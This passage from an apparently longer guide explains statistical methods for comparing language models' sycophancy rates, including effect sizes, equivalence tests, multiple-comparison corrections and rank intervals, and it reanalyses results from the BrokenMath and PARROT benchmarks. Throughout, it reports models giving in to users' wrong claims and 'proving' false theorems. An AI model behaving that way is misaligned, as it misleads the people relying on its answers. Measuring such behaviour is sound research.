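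The odds are the number of caves for each reply that holds firm. Counting firm replies instead of caves inverts the odds ratio, so the choice of outcome doesn't matter. Logistic regression, a common way to compare models while allowing for items and personas, also produces odds ratios. Readers often mistake an odds ratio for a risk ratio, which makes little difference when the rates are 24% and 21%. But at 90% and 80%, the odds ratio is 2.25 and the risk ratio is only 1.13.

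Cohen's h is mainly useful for planning how many replies to collect. A gap of 3 points is easier to detect near 0% than near 50%, because rates near 0% have smaller standard errors. The arcsine in h stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so detecting a given h takes about the same number of replies whatever the rates are. Jacob Cohen's *A Power Primer* (1992) lists pairs of rates with an h of about 0.20, including 5% and 10%, 20% and 29%, and 40% and 50%. Detecting any of these differences with 80% power takes about 392 independent replies per model, while an h of 0.07 takes about 3,000. But h is a poor guide to a difference's consequences, since rates of 0.1% and 0.4% give an h of 0.06, nearly the same as for A and B.

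Cohen's d helps when scores, such as a judge's ratings from 1 to 5, have no natural unit. It adds little for yes/no scores, because the proportion of yes scores determines the standard deviation.

The paired version of Cohen's d, d_z, equals the t-value divided by the square root of the number of pairs (Lakens, 2013, *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*). *A case against default effect sizes in sport and exercise science* (Caldwell and Vigotsky, 2020) classifies it as a signal-to-noise measure, separate from measures of magnitude. d_z describes how consistently one model's score exceeds the other's.

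### The label depends on the unit

Researchers commonly call a d or h of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The label for the difference between A and B depends on what we count as one observation.

| Unit | Effect size | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Single replies | h = 0.07 | Negligible |
| Items, each averaged over 10 personas | d_z = 0.14 | Less than small |
| Personas, each averaged over 300 items | d_z = 0.5 | Medium |

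All three rows describe the same 3-point gap in the same 3,000 cells. Averaging reduces noise, so the gaps for whole personas have a standard deviation of 6 points, compared with 22 for items. If we had tested each persona on 30 items instead of 300, the standard deviation of the persona gaps would have been about 11 points and d_z would have been about 0.28, but using A or B would have been no different.

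d_z also depends on the correlation between the models, r. With equal standard deviations, it equals d divided by √(2(1 − r)). A and B's replies have a correlation of 0.14, and the 3-point gap has a d_z over replies of 0.055. For two near-copies of one model with a correlation of 0.9, the same gap would have a d_z of 0.16.

Caldwell and Vigotsky suggest converting d_z into the probability that a randomly chosen difference is positive. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, a d_z of 0.5 over personas means that A caves in more than B under about 69% of personas. That fits the observed 7 out of 10. The percentage is also much harder to mistake for a measure of harm than the word "medium".

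Effect sizes calculated from the spread of repeated runs can be absurdly large. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of when reasoning models need tools, reports a d above 30 in one comparison because it divides the difference by the spread of three runs that barely differed. The paper warns against reading this d as a conventional effect size.

### Chatbots built to differ

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, March 2026) shows the same problem with ordinary Cohen's d. The researchers developed and checked a questionnaire with 877 people. Raters score eight statements about a chatbot from 1 to 5, such as that it "showed excessive flattery". The statements cover uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement.

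The scale was tested on conversations with two chatbots, one instructed to agree and flatter and the other to challenge the user. People rated some of the conversations, and three language models rated all 838. The last column shows the spread within each group, calculated as the gap divided by d.

| Rater | Flattering bot | Challenging bot | Gap | d | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, second study | 4.09 | 2.70 | 1.39 | 2.32 | 0.60 |
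| People, third study | 3.94 | 2.92 | 1.02 | 1.57 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4 | 4.91 | 2.62 | 2.29 | 4.47 | 0.51 |
| Claude | 4.73 | 2.34 | 2.39 | 4.77 | 0.50 |
| Gemini | 4.81 | 2.77 | 2.04 | 5.09 | 0.40 |

Gemini has the smallest gap of the three models but the largest d, because its scores vary least within each group. Its d is 2.2 times that of the people in the second study. About half of that difference comes from a larger gap and half from a smaller spread. Each person rated only one conversation, so the human spread includes disagreement between raters, which is absent from the spread of a single model's scores.

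The large values of d also obscure a disagreement between people and models in the raw scores. In the second study, people rated the two bots only 0.42 points apart on excitement, while the models rated them 1.85 to 2.21 points apart, a difference four to five times as large. Rehani and colleagues nonetheless conclude that automated raters can do what human raters do.

A d of 5 between bots instructed to behave in opposite ways is not a useful standard for judging the difference between two commercial models. If two such models were 0.1 points apart on this scale, d would be 0.25 with Gemini's spread, which is above the usual threshold for "small", but 0.17 with the spread of the people in the second study, which is below it.

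### Where 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 come from

Cohen proposed the thresholds to help researchers plan sample sizes. He meant a medium effect to be "visible to the naked eye of a careful observer", such as a difference of 7.5 IQ points when the standard deviation is 15. He set a small effect to be noticeably smaller than medium but not trivial, and a large effect to be the same distance above medium. He says he made these definitions subjectively.

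According to Schäfer and Schwarz (2019), in *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, Cohen preferred to compare an effect with earlier results in the same area, but they show that this is difficult too. The median correlation was 0.36 in 900 randomly drawn psychology results, but 0.16 in 93 results from studies whose plans the researchers had registered beforehand. Typical published effects may therefore be far larger than typical true ones.

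The thresholds fit model comparisons even less well. The standard deviation Cohen used described differences between people, which a psychologist can't choose, whereas the spread across benchmark items depends on which items someone wrote and changes when very easy and very hard ones are added. There are also no agreed thresholds for d_z. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, offers either the usual 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 or the lower values 0.14, 0.35 and 0.57, and says that neither set is objectively correct. Under the lower set, the gap between A and B over items is about at the threshold for "small".

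The size of a difference on any of these scales also doesn't determine its importance. *Denouncing the use of field-specific effect size distributions to inform magnitude* (Panzarella, Beribisky and Cribbie, 2021) mentions research on aspirin and deaths from heart attacks, where a correlation of 0.02 was important because it represented many lives.

### Choosing the smallest gap that matters

We can decide in advance on the smallest difference of interest instead of borrowing a label. Any smaller difference would not affect our decision.

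The best way to decide how large a difference must be to matter is to look at its consequences. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from medicine. On a 100-millimetre scale for back pain, researchers use 9 millimetres as the smallest difference that matters, because that is where patients start to say they feel slightly better. The same method would work less well for sycophancy, since a flattered user may not notice anything wrong.

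We can judge a difference by counting the replies it affects. Suppose a product handles a million conversations a day, and the user insists on a mistake in 1% of them. A 3-point gap in sycophancy rate then means 300 extra sycophantic replies a day. Whether that is too many depends on what users do with the answers. Most might be arguing about film trivia, or some might be deciding how much medicine to take. The 1% is a guess, and people can reasonably disagree about how much harm is acceptable.

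We could also base the margin on human behaviour. Rehani and colleagues summarize a 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues, which compared language models with people on open-ended questions and on posts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they were in the wrong. The models scored substantially higher on all five kinds of deference the study measured. The margin could be, say, a tenth of the difference between the models' scores and people's. But that fraction is arbitrary, strangers on the forum may be blunter than a friend or a doctor would be, and human behaviour may not be the right target.

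A third approach is to base the margin on the spread among current models. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) treats gaps below 5 points as negligible because 30 to 48 points separated two tiers of models, and it also tests margins of 3 and 7 points. A margin chosen this way can identify models that are close by today's standards, but it has little to do with whether the difference matters. If next year's models all fell within 4 points of one another, this approach would give a margin of about half a point, though each extra sycophantic reply would do as much harm as before. Panzarella and colleagues object to judging effects by the distribution of other effects for much the same reason.

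Some researchers set the margin at a fraction of the standard deviation. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because that is about 0.2 standard deviations. If we applied the 0.2 rule to single yes/no replies from A and B, the margin would be more than 8 points, and we could call a model that caves in 21% of the time equivalent to one that caves in 29% of the time.

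When there is no better basis for choosing a margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the study can reliably test. This margin reflects the limits of the data, but it is wider for smaller and noisier studies.

The choice of margin can decide whether two models count as equivalent. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), 5 of 10 pairs of models were equivalent at a margin of 0.02 in prediction loss, and all 10 were equivalent at 0.03. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compares people's ratings of two audio systems on a 5-point scale and uses a margin of 0.25. The 90% interval for the difference ran from 0.002 to 0.229, so the systems passed the equivalence test. Under the 0.2 rule, the margin would have been about 0.18 and they would have failed.

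### Two one-sided tests

A non-significant gap doesn't show that two models are equally sycophantic. An equivalence test, like the one in the SycEval audit, uses the null hypothesis that the gap is at least as large as the margin, and supports equivalence only if the data reject that hypothesis.

The usual method is the two one-sided tests (TOST) procedure. For A and B, we use a margin of 5 points and the standard error of 2.07 points that allows for new personas.

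1. Test whether the true gap could be −5 points or lower. The observed gap is (3 + 5)/2.07 = 3.9 standard errors above that, so we can reject it (p < 0.001).
2. Test whether the true gap could be +5 points or higher. The observed gap is (5 − 3)/2.07 = 0.97 standard errors below that, which isn't enough (p = 0.17).
3. Declare equivalence only if both tests are significant. Here one isn't, so we can't.

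We get the same answer by checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies within the margin. It runs from 3 − 1.645 × 2.07 to 3 + 1.645 × 2.07, or −0.4 to 6.4 points. The interval is 90% because each of the two tests leaves 5% in one tail. Running both tests doesn't raise the error rate, since the true gap can't be beyond both limits at once. With only ten personas, a t-distribution would be more accurate and would widen the interval to about −0.7 to 6.7, but the conclusion would be the same.

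The ordinary test is not significant either (p = 0.15), so we have shown neither a difference nor equivalence. Lakens describes four combinations of results from the two tests, and we can get all four from our data by changing the claim or the margin.

| Personas | Margin | 90% interval | Significant difference | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only these ten | ±5 | 0.9 to 5.1 | Yes | No |
| Only these ten | ±6 | 0.9 to 5.1 | Yes | Yes |
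| Users in general | ±5 | −0.4 to 6.4 | No | No |
| Users in general | ±7 | −0.4 to 6.4 | No | Yes |

The gap in the second row is real for these personas but smaller than the 6 points we decided to care about.

Researchers should also choose the margin before they see the data. Otherwise, someone who sees the upper limit of 6.4 in the table could pick a margin of 7 and claim equivalence. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) avoids this problem by reporting the smallest margin that each result would pass as an exclusion bound, without claiming equivalence. For A and B, we could likewise say that the data rule out gaps of more than 6.4 points in either direction.

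Showing that two models are equivalent takes a lot of data. If A and B were identical, a standard error of 2.07 would let us declare them equivalent within 5 points only 56% of the time. To raise that to 80%, we would need a standard error of 1.7. If the true gap were 3 points, it would be only 2 points inside the margin, and we would need a standard error of 0.8 for the same 80% chance. With 300 items, we couldn't get the standard error that low no matter how many personas we added.

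*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) notes that the number of items needed depends on how often two models disagree on individual items. With one reply per item, no true gap and a margin of 2 points, Lakens's formula gives about 2,100 independent items if the models disagree on 10% of them and 6,400 if they disagree on 30%. The compression paper's planning values seem too optimistic because they use 0.84 for the power term where Lakens uses 1.28. When there is no true gap, this gives about 60% power instead of the stated 80%.

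A buyer often needs to rule out a difference in only one direction. Suppose a company uses A and wants to switch to B because B is cheaper. It can run a non-inferiority test to check whether B could be worse than A by more than a tolerable margin. With a margin of 2 points, the observed gap is (3 + 2)/2.07 = 2.4 standard errors from that limit, so the company can rule out that B is more than 2 points worse (p < 0.02), even though the same data can't show a difference or equivalence.

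Someone who wants to claim that A is meaningfully worse can use a minimum-effect test, which Lakens covers in the textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*. It tests whether the gap exceeds the smallest gap of interest, rather than zero. Even for the ten tested personas alone, we can't reject a true gap of 1 point or less (p = 0.06).

### Bayes factors

A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. One hypothesis is usually that the gap between the models is exactly zero. The other is that the models differ, and it needs a prior for the gaps we would expect if they do. A Bayes factor near 1 means that the data hardly favour either hypothesis.

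For A and B with random personas, suppose the second hypothesis is that gaps are centred on zero with a standard deviation of 3 points. The Bayes factor is then 1.2 in favour of a difference. If we expect much larger gaps, with a standard deviation of 20 points, it is 3.4 in favour of no difference, because the second hypothesis then spreads its predictions over tens of points and gives a 3-point gap little probability.

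The Bayes factor also depends on the prior when we limit the claim to the ten tested personas, where the ordinary test gives p = 0.02. It is 4.2 in favour of a difference with the narrow prior and about 1 with the wide one. A researcher who reports a Bayes factor should therefore state the prior, and preferably show the result for several priors.

Exact equality is also an odd hypothesis for two separately trained models, which almost certainly differ by some fraction of a point. We can instead calculate the probability that the gap lies within the margin. If we treat every gap as equally plausible before seeing the data, the probability that A and B are within 5 points of each other is 83%, which is one minus the equivalence test's p-value of 0.17. That may be enough for someone choosing between two chatbots for casual use, though it falls short of the 95% that the equivalence test in effect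 requires.

Lakens recommends equivalence tests for controlling how often we wrongly declare two things equivalent, and does not object to reporting Bayesian results alongside them. Either way, someone has to choose a margin or a prior, so it helps to publish the score difference and its standard error, which let readers repeat the calculation with their own choice.

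## What happens when many models and conditions are compared at once?

The p-value of 0.02 for models A and B is calculated as if we planned and ran only one test. Published comparisons usually cover several models and often several personas or prompts, and each extra test adds another chance of a false positive.

Six models form 15 pairs. If no two of them truly differ, testing every pair at the 5% level produces 0.75 false positives on average. Testing every pair under each of 10 personas takes 150 tests and produces an average of 7.5. A researcher could then report seven or eight significant differences that are all noise, even though each test was done correctly.

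The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests. For 15 independent tests it would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. The 15 pairwise tests among six models aren't independent, because each model appears in five pairs. Their family-wise error rate is about 37% if all the scores are equally noisy and equally correlated. Mandujano Reyes simulated four tied models answering the same 400 questions. At least one of the six pairs came out significant in 19.2% of runs, compared with 26.5% for independent tests. The overlap between pairs means false positives tend to occur together, but it doesn't reduce their average number.

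### Bonferroni, Holm and the false discovery rate

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. In Mandujano Reyes's simulation, it brought the family-wise error rate down to 4.2%. With 15 pairs, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.0033. At a standard error of 1.27 points, this raises the smallest significant gap from 2.5 to 3.7 points, and keeping the same power takes about 1.8 times as many items.

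Holm's procedure also keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5%, and it misses fewer real differences. We sort the m p-values from smallest to largest and compare the kth one with

0.05 / (m − k + 1)

We stop at the first p-value above its cutoff and treat it and all larger ones as not significant. The cutoffs rise because each hypothesis we reject leaves fewer that could still produce a false positive.

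The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the significant results. With m tests, we find the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, then count that result and all those with smaller p-values as significant.

Suppose A is a company's current model, and we test it against six possible replacements, including B. The p-value for B is 0.018 before rounding.

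| Compared with A | p-value | Bonferroni cutoff | Holm cutoff | Benjamini-Hochberg cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 0.002 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| Model D | 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| Model E | 0.012 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| Model B | 0.018 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| Model F | 0.044 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| Model G | 0.410 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Five of the differences are significant without correction, four with Benjamini-Hochberg, three with Holm and one with Bonferroni. The difference between A and B remains significant only with the Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

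Holm suits a published ranking, because readers take every position in it as a claim, and a single false positive puts two models in an order the data don't support. It works however the tests depend on each other, and there is little reason to use Bonferroni instead, except that it is simpler. Benjamini-Hochberg suits an exploratory search, such as screening 150 combinations of model pair and persona for a few to retest on new items, where a false positive leads only to an unnecessary retest. Its guarantee requires tests that are independent or positively dependent in certain ways. The guarantee also applies to the list as a whole, so the results closest to the cutoff are more likely to be false than those at the top.

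### Which tests to correct together

All three corrections depend on which tests the analyst counts as one family. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) groups tests by the claim they support. The 16 tests behind its main claims form one family, and 24 robustness checks form another. Seven of the 16 were significant before correction, and six remained significant after the Holm correction. The one that lost significance was a negative control, a test included because it should show no effect.

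The family of tests includes those left out of the report. Chandrahas corrected for all 36 pairs of nine models, although his table shows only the eight pairs with neighbouring scores, and nobody could have known which pairs those would be before seeing the scores. *MoE–LoRA Methods for Multilingual Adaptation* (2026) likewise corrects for all 28 pairs of its eight systems, so that the size of the family doesn't depend on which systems score highest.

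The three gaps that Chandrahas found not significant were 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, yet all have an adjusted p-value of 0.065. Under Holm's procedure, a result with a larger raw p-value never gets a smaller adjusted one, so results with different raw p-values can end up with the same adjusted value. Adjusted p-values are therefore a poor guide to which of two results has stronger evidence.

The SycEval audit, *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, reports its Holm correction for three different families of tests. The p-value for the difference in how two models reacted to a moved instruction was 0.0059. If all smaller p-values in the family pass, this one passes Holm when at most eight tests, including itself, have p-values of 0.0059 or larger, and fails when nine or more do. Someone who defined the family after seeing the p-values could therefore make this result pass or fail.

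### Six models on one benchmark

Mandujano Reyes analyzes all the models' scores together with a mixed model, a statistical model that combines fixed and random effects:

s(i, c, m) = μ + α(m) + u(c) + δ(i, c) + ε(i, c, m)

Here s(i, c, m) is language model m's score on question i in subject c, and μ is the overall average. The fixed effect α(m) is model m's difference from that average. The random effects u(c) and δ(i, c) describe how easy the subject and the question are, and ε is the remaining noise.

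The six small open models answered 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions, with accuracies from 23.8% to 29.1%. A single test of whether the models differ at all gives p = 0.0005, but it doesn't identify which ones differ. Five pairs of models differ significantly in paired tests, but only three still do after a Bonferroni or Holm correction. The other two have gaps of 3.7 and 3.3 points and p-values of about 0.01. All five would remain significant with a Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

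The first version of the mixed model left out the question term δ(i, c), and the standard error of a gap was 1.57 points, about the same as without pairing. Adding the term, which pairs the models' scores on each question, reduced the standard error to 1.30 points.

In the corrected version, only two pairs pass Bonferroni. The pair with the third-smallest p-value, Mistral 7B v0.1 against Yi 6B, narrowly fails, with p = 0.0034 against a cutoff of 0.0033. Mandujano Reyes presents this as an example of how a borderline claim can depend on the choice between two sound procedures. I think it is mainly a reason not to use Bonferroni. Holm's cutoff for this pair is 0.0038, so it would pass. It would also pass under Tukey's method, which is designed for comparing all pairs and gives it an adjusted p-value of 0.040.

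The mixed model has two limits when used to estimate gaps between language models. First, the subject effect u(c) is the same for every language model, so it cancels from the gap, and the standard error doesn't account for one model being better at law and another at physics. Kotawala found that such differences can matter a great deal. Accounting for them requires a model-by-subject term, like the model-by-persona term for A and B. Second, the mixed model gives every pair a standard error of 1.30 points, whereas the standard errors from the paired tests range from 1.13 for Yi 6B and its chat version to 1.40 for Qwen 1.5 and Mistral 7B v0.1.

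### Significant for one model but not for the other

A change to the prompt can have a significant effect on one model but not on another, even when the difference between the two effects isn't significant. Researchers often mistakenly conclude from such results that the models respond differently. *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*, a blog post, gives an example with two estimates, 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. Only the first is significant, but the difference between them is 15 with a standard error of 14.1, so it is only 1.1 standard errors from zero.

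The same thing happens with the personas in the fictional comparison. Each persona's gap between A and B has a standard error of about 3.1 points, so the gap of 10 is significant and the gaps of 6 are not. But 10 and 6 differ by only 4 points, and the standard error of that difference is about 4.3.

Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, describe this error as very common and recommend comparing the two effects directly in one test. To test whether a prompt change affects A and B differently, we calculate for each item

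Dᵢ = (A's score with the change − A's score without it) − (B's score with the change − B's score without it)

We then divide the average of these values by its standard error, calculated as for any other paired gap. This is an interaction test.

An interaction test can also find a difference that separate tests miss. Suppose the change raises A's rate of caving in by 3 points and lowers B's by 3, and each estimate has a standard error of 2. Neither effect is significant (p = 0.13 for each). If the two estimates are independent, the 6-point difference between them has a standard error of 2.8 and p = 0.03.

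Psychologists made the same mistake in a well-known experiment on oxytocin. The hormone had a significant effect on how much money people transferred in a game involving trust (p = 0.04, one-sided) but not in a game involving only risk (p = 0.98). *Estimation for Better Inference in Neuroscience* criticizes the conclusion that oxytocin specifically affects trust, because the researchers never tested the difference between the two effects.

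Interaction tests need a lot of data. If we split the same replies equally between two conditions, the difference between the two gaps has twice the standard error of their average, so detecting an interaction as large as the average gap takes four times as many items as detecting the average gap itself. *Introduction to Trial‐Level Subgroup Analysis*, a tutorial on medical trials, says that researchers sometimes raise the significance threshold for interactions from 5% to 10% for this reason, but should agree on this in advance.

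### Choices made after seeing the data

Analysts can also make many comparisons without running many tests, by choosing how to analyze the results after seeing them. In a sycophancy study, for example, a researcher could report the flip rate, the share of right answers given up, or a judge's rating. With three independent measures and no true difference, the chance that at least one is significant is 14%. Real measures overlap, so the chance is usually lower, but readers can't correct for measures the study doesn't report.

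Choosing a one-sided test after seeing which model did worse raises the false positive rate from 5% to 10%. When the disagreements split nine to three, the normal-approximation test gave a two-sided p of 0.08, and the one-sided p would be 0.04. Shah and colleagues also used one-sided tests, but they had at least predicted a direction.

Excluding items can distort the result even more. Suppose the 300 item-level gaps between A and B follow a bell curve, and we drop the 15 items where A did best relative to B because they look like outliers. B's average lead rises from 3 points to about 5.4, and z rises from 2.4 to 4.6. If we instead drop the 15 items where B did best relative to A, the lead falls to about 0.6 points. A researcher could plausibly justify either exclusion, for example by saying the questions were ambiguous.

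Selecting a subset by its results is equally misleading. Makin and Orban de Xivry call it circular analysis when researchers use the same data to pick out a group and then to test it. For example, we might select the items on which A caved in and rerun them with a new system prompt. A would probably cave in less often even if the prompt had no effect, because it caved in on some of those items by chance the first time. To measure the prompt's effect, we would need to rerun the items with the old prompt too.

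Preregistration means publishing the analysis plan before collecting the data. For a sycophancy comparison, the plan should name the main measure, the items and personas, the exclusion rules, the test and the family of comparisons. *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026) specifies a primary family of ten comparisons between its own model and others, and applies Holm's procedure only to those. It reports the secondary comparisons with unadjusted intervals. This way, adding secondary comparisons doesn't reduce the power of the primary tests.

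Preregistration is easier to evade with language models than with clinical trials, because anyone can run a benchmark privately in an afternoon and then register the plan that worked. New items that nobody has run are better protection. For an exploratory result, researchers can get much of the same protection by finding the result on half the items and checking it on the other half, as with the worst persona.

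### The dispute over thresholds

Some statisticians would drop significance thresholds altogether. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) argues that the problem goes well beyond results near the threshold. Most researchers would dismiss p = 0.2 and take p = 0.005 as strong evidence, but these correspond to z-scores of 1.3 and 2.8. If two runs of the same experiment gave these results, the difference between them would be about 1.1 standard errors, which could easily be chance. Critics also object that rejecting a gap of exactly zero tells us little, since exact equality was never plausible.

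One reply to this last point is that a test also indicates direction. Even if we are sure that A and B differ, we may not know which is more sycophantic, and a significant result is evidence of which one is. Another reply is that we can't say how often a procedure makes false claims without a rule for when it makes a claim. Fixing that rule in advance also leaves authors less room to interpret results to suit themselves.

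I find the need to make a decision a less convincing defense of thresholds. If a company must choose between A and B, they cost the same, and it has no other reason to prefer A, then an estimated 3-point lead for B is a reason to choose B even at p = 0.15. Switching costs or possible harm to some users would change the decision, but the 5% threshold doesn't account for either.

Instead of correcting many p-values, we can shrink the estimates towards their average. For the ten personas, about a quarter of the variance in the observed gaps is noise, so we would move each gap about a quarter of the way towards the average of 3 points. The largest gap falls from 13 to about 10 points, and the lowest rises from −6 to about −4. This makes the extremes less misleading without declaring any persona's gap significant. I would publish every gap with its interval and use the corrected threshold only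 for claims that one model is worse than another.

### Reporting ranks with their uncertainty

Picking the top model on a leaderboard also means selecting a result after seeing the data, and luck is part of why that model came first. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate how much this inflates the top score. They repeatedly redraw tasks from a benchmark and measure how far the winner's score on each redraw exceeds that model's original score. On SWE-bench Verified, with 173 entries and 500 tasks, they estimate an inflation of 0.9 points for the two leaders tied at 79.2%.

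The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of the increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Those seven may still reflect real improvements, because luck had probably inflated the previous records too. A paired test between the old and new leaders would be more informative. The correction seems to work well on average. When Xu and colleagues ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and checked them on the other half, the correction reduced the average error in the top score from 2.4 points to 0.7 across 14 benchmarks.

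Redrawing the tasks also shows how uncertain the ranks are. The top two entries came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of redraws, and the third-placed entry came first in 26.4%. The 80% interval for each of the top two runs from rank 1 to rank 6.

Ordinary bootstrapping gives unreliable rank intervals when models are truly tied. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) simulated this case and found that bootstrap intervals covered the true ranks only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for a method based on Holm's procedure. Xu and colleagues avoid the problem by drawing 268 tasks per bootstrap sample instead of the benchmark's full 500. But smaller samples are noisier, so their rank intervals may be somewhat too wide.

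The method based on Holm's procedure needs only the results of the pairwise tests. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models that are significantly better. Its worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number that are significantly worse. We can apply this to the three pairs that remained significant after correction in Mandujano Reyes's paired tests.

| Model | Accuracy | Significantly better than | Possible ranks |
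|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 29.1% | Yi 6B, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 1 to 4 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 27.8% | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 1 to 5 |
| Yi 6B Chat | 27.1% | None | 1 to 6 |
| Qwen 1.5 7B Chat | 25.5% | None | 1 to 6 |
| Yi 6B | 25.3% | None | 2 to 6 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 23.8% | None | 3 to 6 |

These intervals are simultaneous because the correction covered all 15 pairs, so all six should be right together in 95% of repetitions. We need simultaneous intervals if we look at the ranking first and then discuss whichever model came top. A marginal interval is narrower, but its 95% guarantee applies only to one model chosen in advance. *csranks* (2024), a package for the statistical language R, calculates both kinds, as well as a set of models that could be among the best few.

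Rank intervals depend on the unit of analysis, just as a single gap does. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) compared 15 models on 57 MMLU subjects with 100 prompt wordings. When they treated every answer as independent, each model had only one possible rank. When they treated the subjects as a sample, the intervals overlapped, and three models could have ranked fourth. The intervals also overlapped when they treated every answer as independent but counted a model as better only if it led by more than 2 points.

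Some leaderboards instead group tied models into tiers, which are easier to read but can hide real differences. Xu and colleagues put models in the same tier if their rank intervals all share at least one rank. By this rule, 13 entries share the top tier on SWE-bench Verified with 80% intervals, and 24 do with 95% intervals. The six models in the table would all share one tier because each could rank third or fourth, even though the first is significantly better than the last. A leaderboard that uses tiers should also list which pairs differ significantly.

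## How well do published sycophancy comparisons support their claims?

Several sycophancy benchmarks publish enough rates and counts for readers to test the gaps between models. Unless we cite a source, we calculated the standard errors, intervals and correlations below from those numbers, assuming that items are independent. Newer models have replaced most of those tested, so the results are more useful as examples of method than as a guide to current models.

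### A gap that survives almost everything

In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) asked ten models to prove false theorems. They took problems from 2025 mathematics competitions and had GPT-5 mini change each one into a plausible false statement. An International Mathematical Olympiad medallist then checked and refined the statements. Of the 504 problems kept, 321 originally asked for a proof and 183 for a final answer. A reply counted as sycophantic if the model missed the flaw and "proved" the statement. GPT-5 did this on 29.0% of problems and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 70.2%.

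If each model answered each problem once, the unpaired standard error of this 41-point gap is 2.9 points, with an interval from about 36 to 47. Accounting for pairing can't overturn the result, because it could raise the standard error to 4.1 points at most. Clustering is unlikely to overturn it either, because the gap would still be 2.6 standard errors from zero even if clustering multiplied the variance by 31.5, the largest factor Kotawala found.

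The judge was a majority vote over three calls to GPT-5 mini, and it agreed with human labels on 95% of 250 replies. To create a 41-point gap between two equally sycophantic models, the judge would have to misjudge about a fifth of each model's replies, in opposite directions. Differences in mathematical ability don't seem to explain the gap. On the proof problems that each model could solve in their original form, GPT-5 accepted 21.5% of the false versions and DeepSeek accepted 57.3%.

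The prompt matters much more. When Petrov and colleagues told models to check whether the problem was correct before solving it, DeepSeek's rate fell by 34.1 points, to about 36%. The 41-point gap is therefore good evidence about these models under a plain prompt, but a company that writes its own instructions might see a much smaller gap.

The paper also calls GPT-5 the best model, based on a 4.7-point lead over GPT-OSS-120B. An unpaired comparison gives an interval of about −1 to 10 points for that lead (p = 0.10). A paired comparison would make the lead significant if the two models' results had a correlation above about 0.3. This is plausible, but the paper's main table gives only averages, which aren't enough to check it. With a Bonferroni correction for all 45 pairs of models, a lead would have to be about 10 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison, so even GPT-5's 8.5-point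 lead over third-placed Gemini 2.5 Pro would be too small.

Which model ranks last depends on the mix of problems. DeepSeek is worst overall, 5.1 points behind Qwen3-235B, but Qwen does worse on the proof problems, accepting 78.8% of false statements compared with DeepSeek's 67.3%. Proofs make up 64% of the benchmark, and if they made up more than about three quarters, Qwen would be last.

### A near-tie that hides a difference

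*PARROT*, by Çelebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, tested 22 models on 1,302 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Each model answered every question twice at temperature zero, once with the question alone and once after a supposed expert, such as an experienced physician, insisted that a wrong option was correct.

GPT-4.1 then gave the expert's answer to 133 questions, a follow rate of 10.2%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 140 (10.8%). The gap is half a percentage point, with an unpaired interval from −1.8 to 2.9 points, so these results don't show which model has the lower follow rate. A paired test would find a difference only if the models disagreed on 12 or fewer of the 1,302 questions.

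The paper reports no intervals, but its appendix sorts every model's answers into eight categories, three of which make up the follow rate. This breakdown is more useful than intervals would have been.

| Answers that match the expert's claim | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Already given before the claim | 83 | 44 |
| Switched from the right answer | 31 | 73 |
| Switched from another wrong answer | 19 | 23 |
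| Total | 133 | 140 |

The first row isn't evidence of sycophancy, because the model had chosen that option before anyone argued for it. A program picked the expert's answer at random from the three wrong options, so a model that gets a question wrong will already agree with the expert about a third of the time. GPT-4.1 initially got 291 questions wrong, so we would expect about 97 matches by chance, close to the 83 observed. Claude got 146 wrong, so we would expect about 49, compared with 44 observed. The follow rate therefore makes less accurate models look more sycophantic even if they ignore the expert.

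Without the first row, GPT-4.1 switched to the expert's answer on 3.8% of questions and Claude on 7.4%, a gap of 3.5 points, or 3.9 standard errors. Claude started with more right answers to lose, but the result is similar if we count only the questions each model first got right. GPT-4.1 switched to the expert's answer on 3.1% of those and Claude on 6.3%. I would trust this comparison more than the near-tie, but with some caution because the appendix isn't fully consistent. Its categories imply that GPT-4.1 changed 16% of its answers, while another table gives 7.8%.

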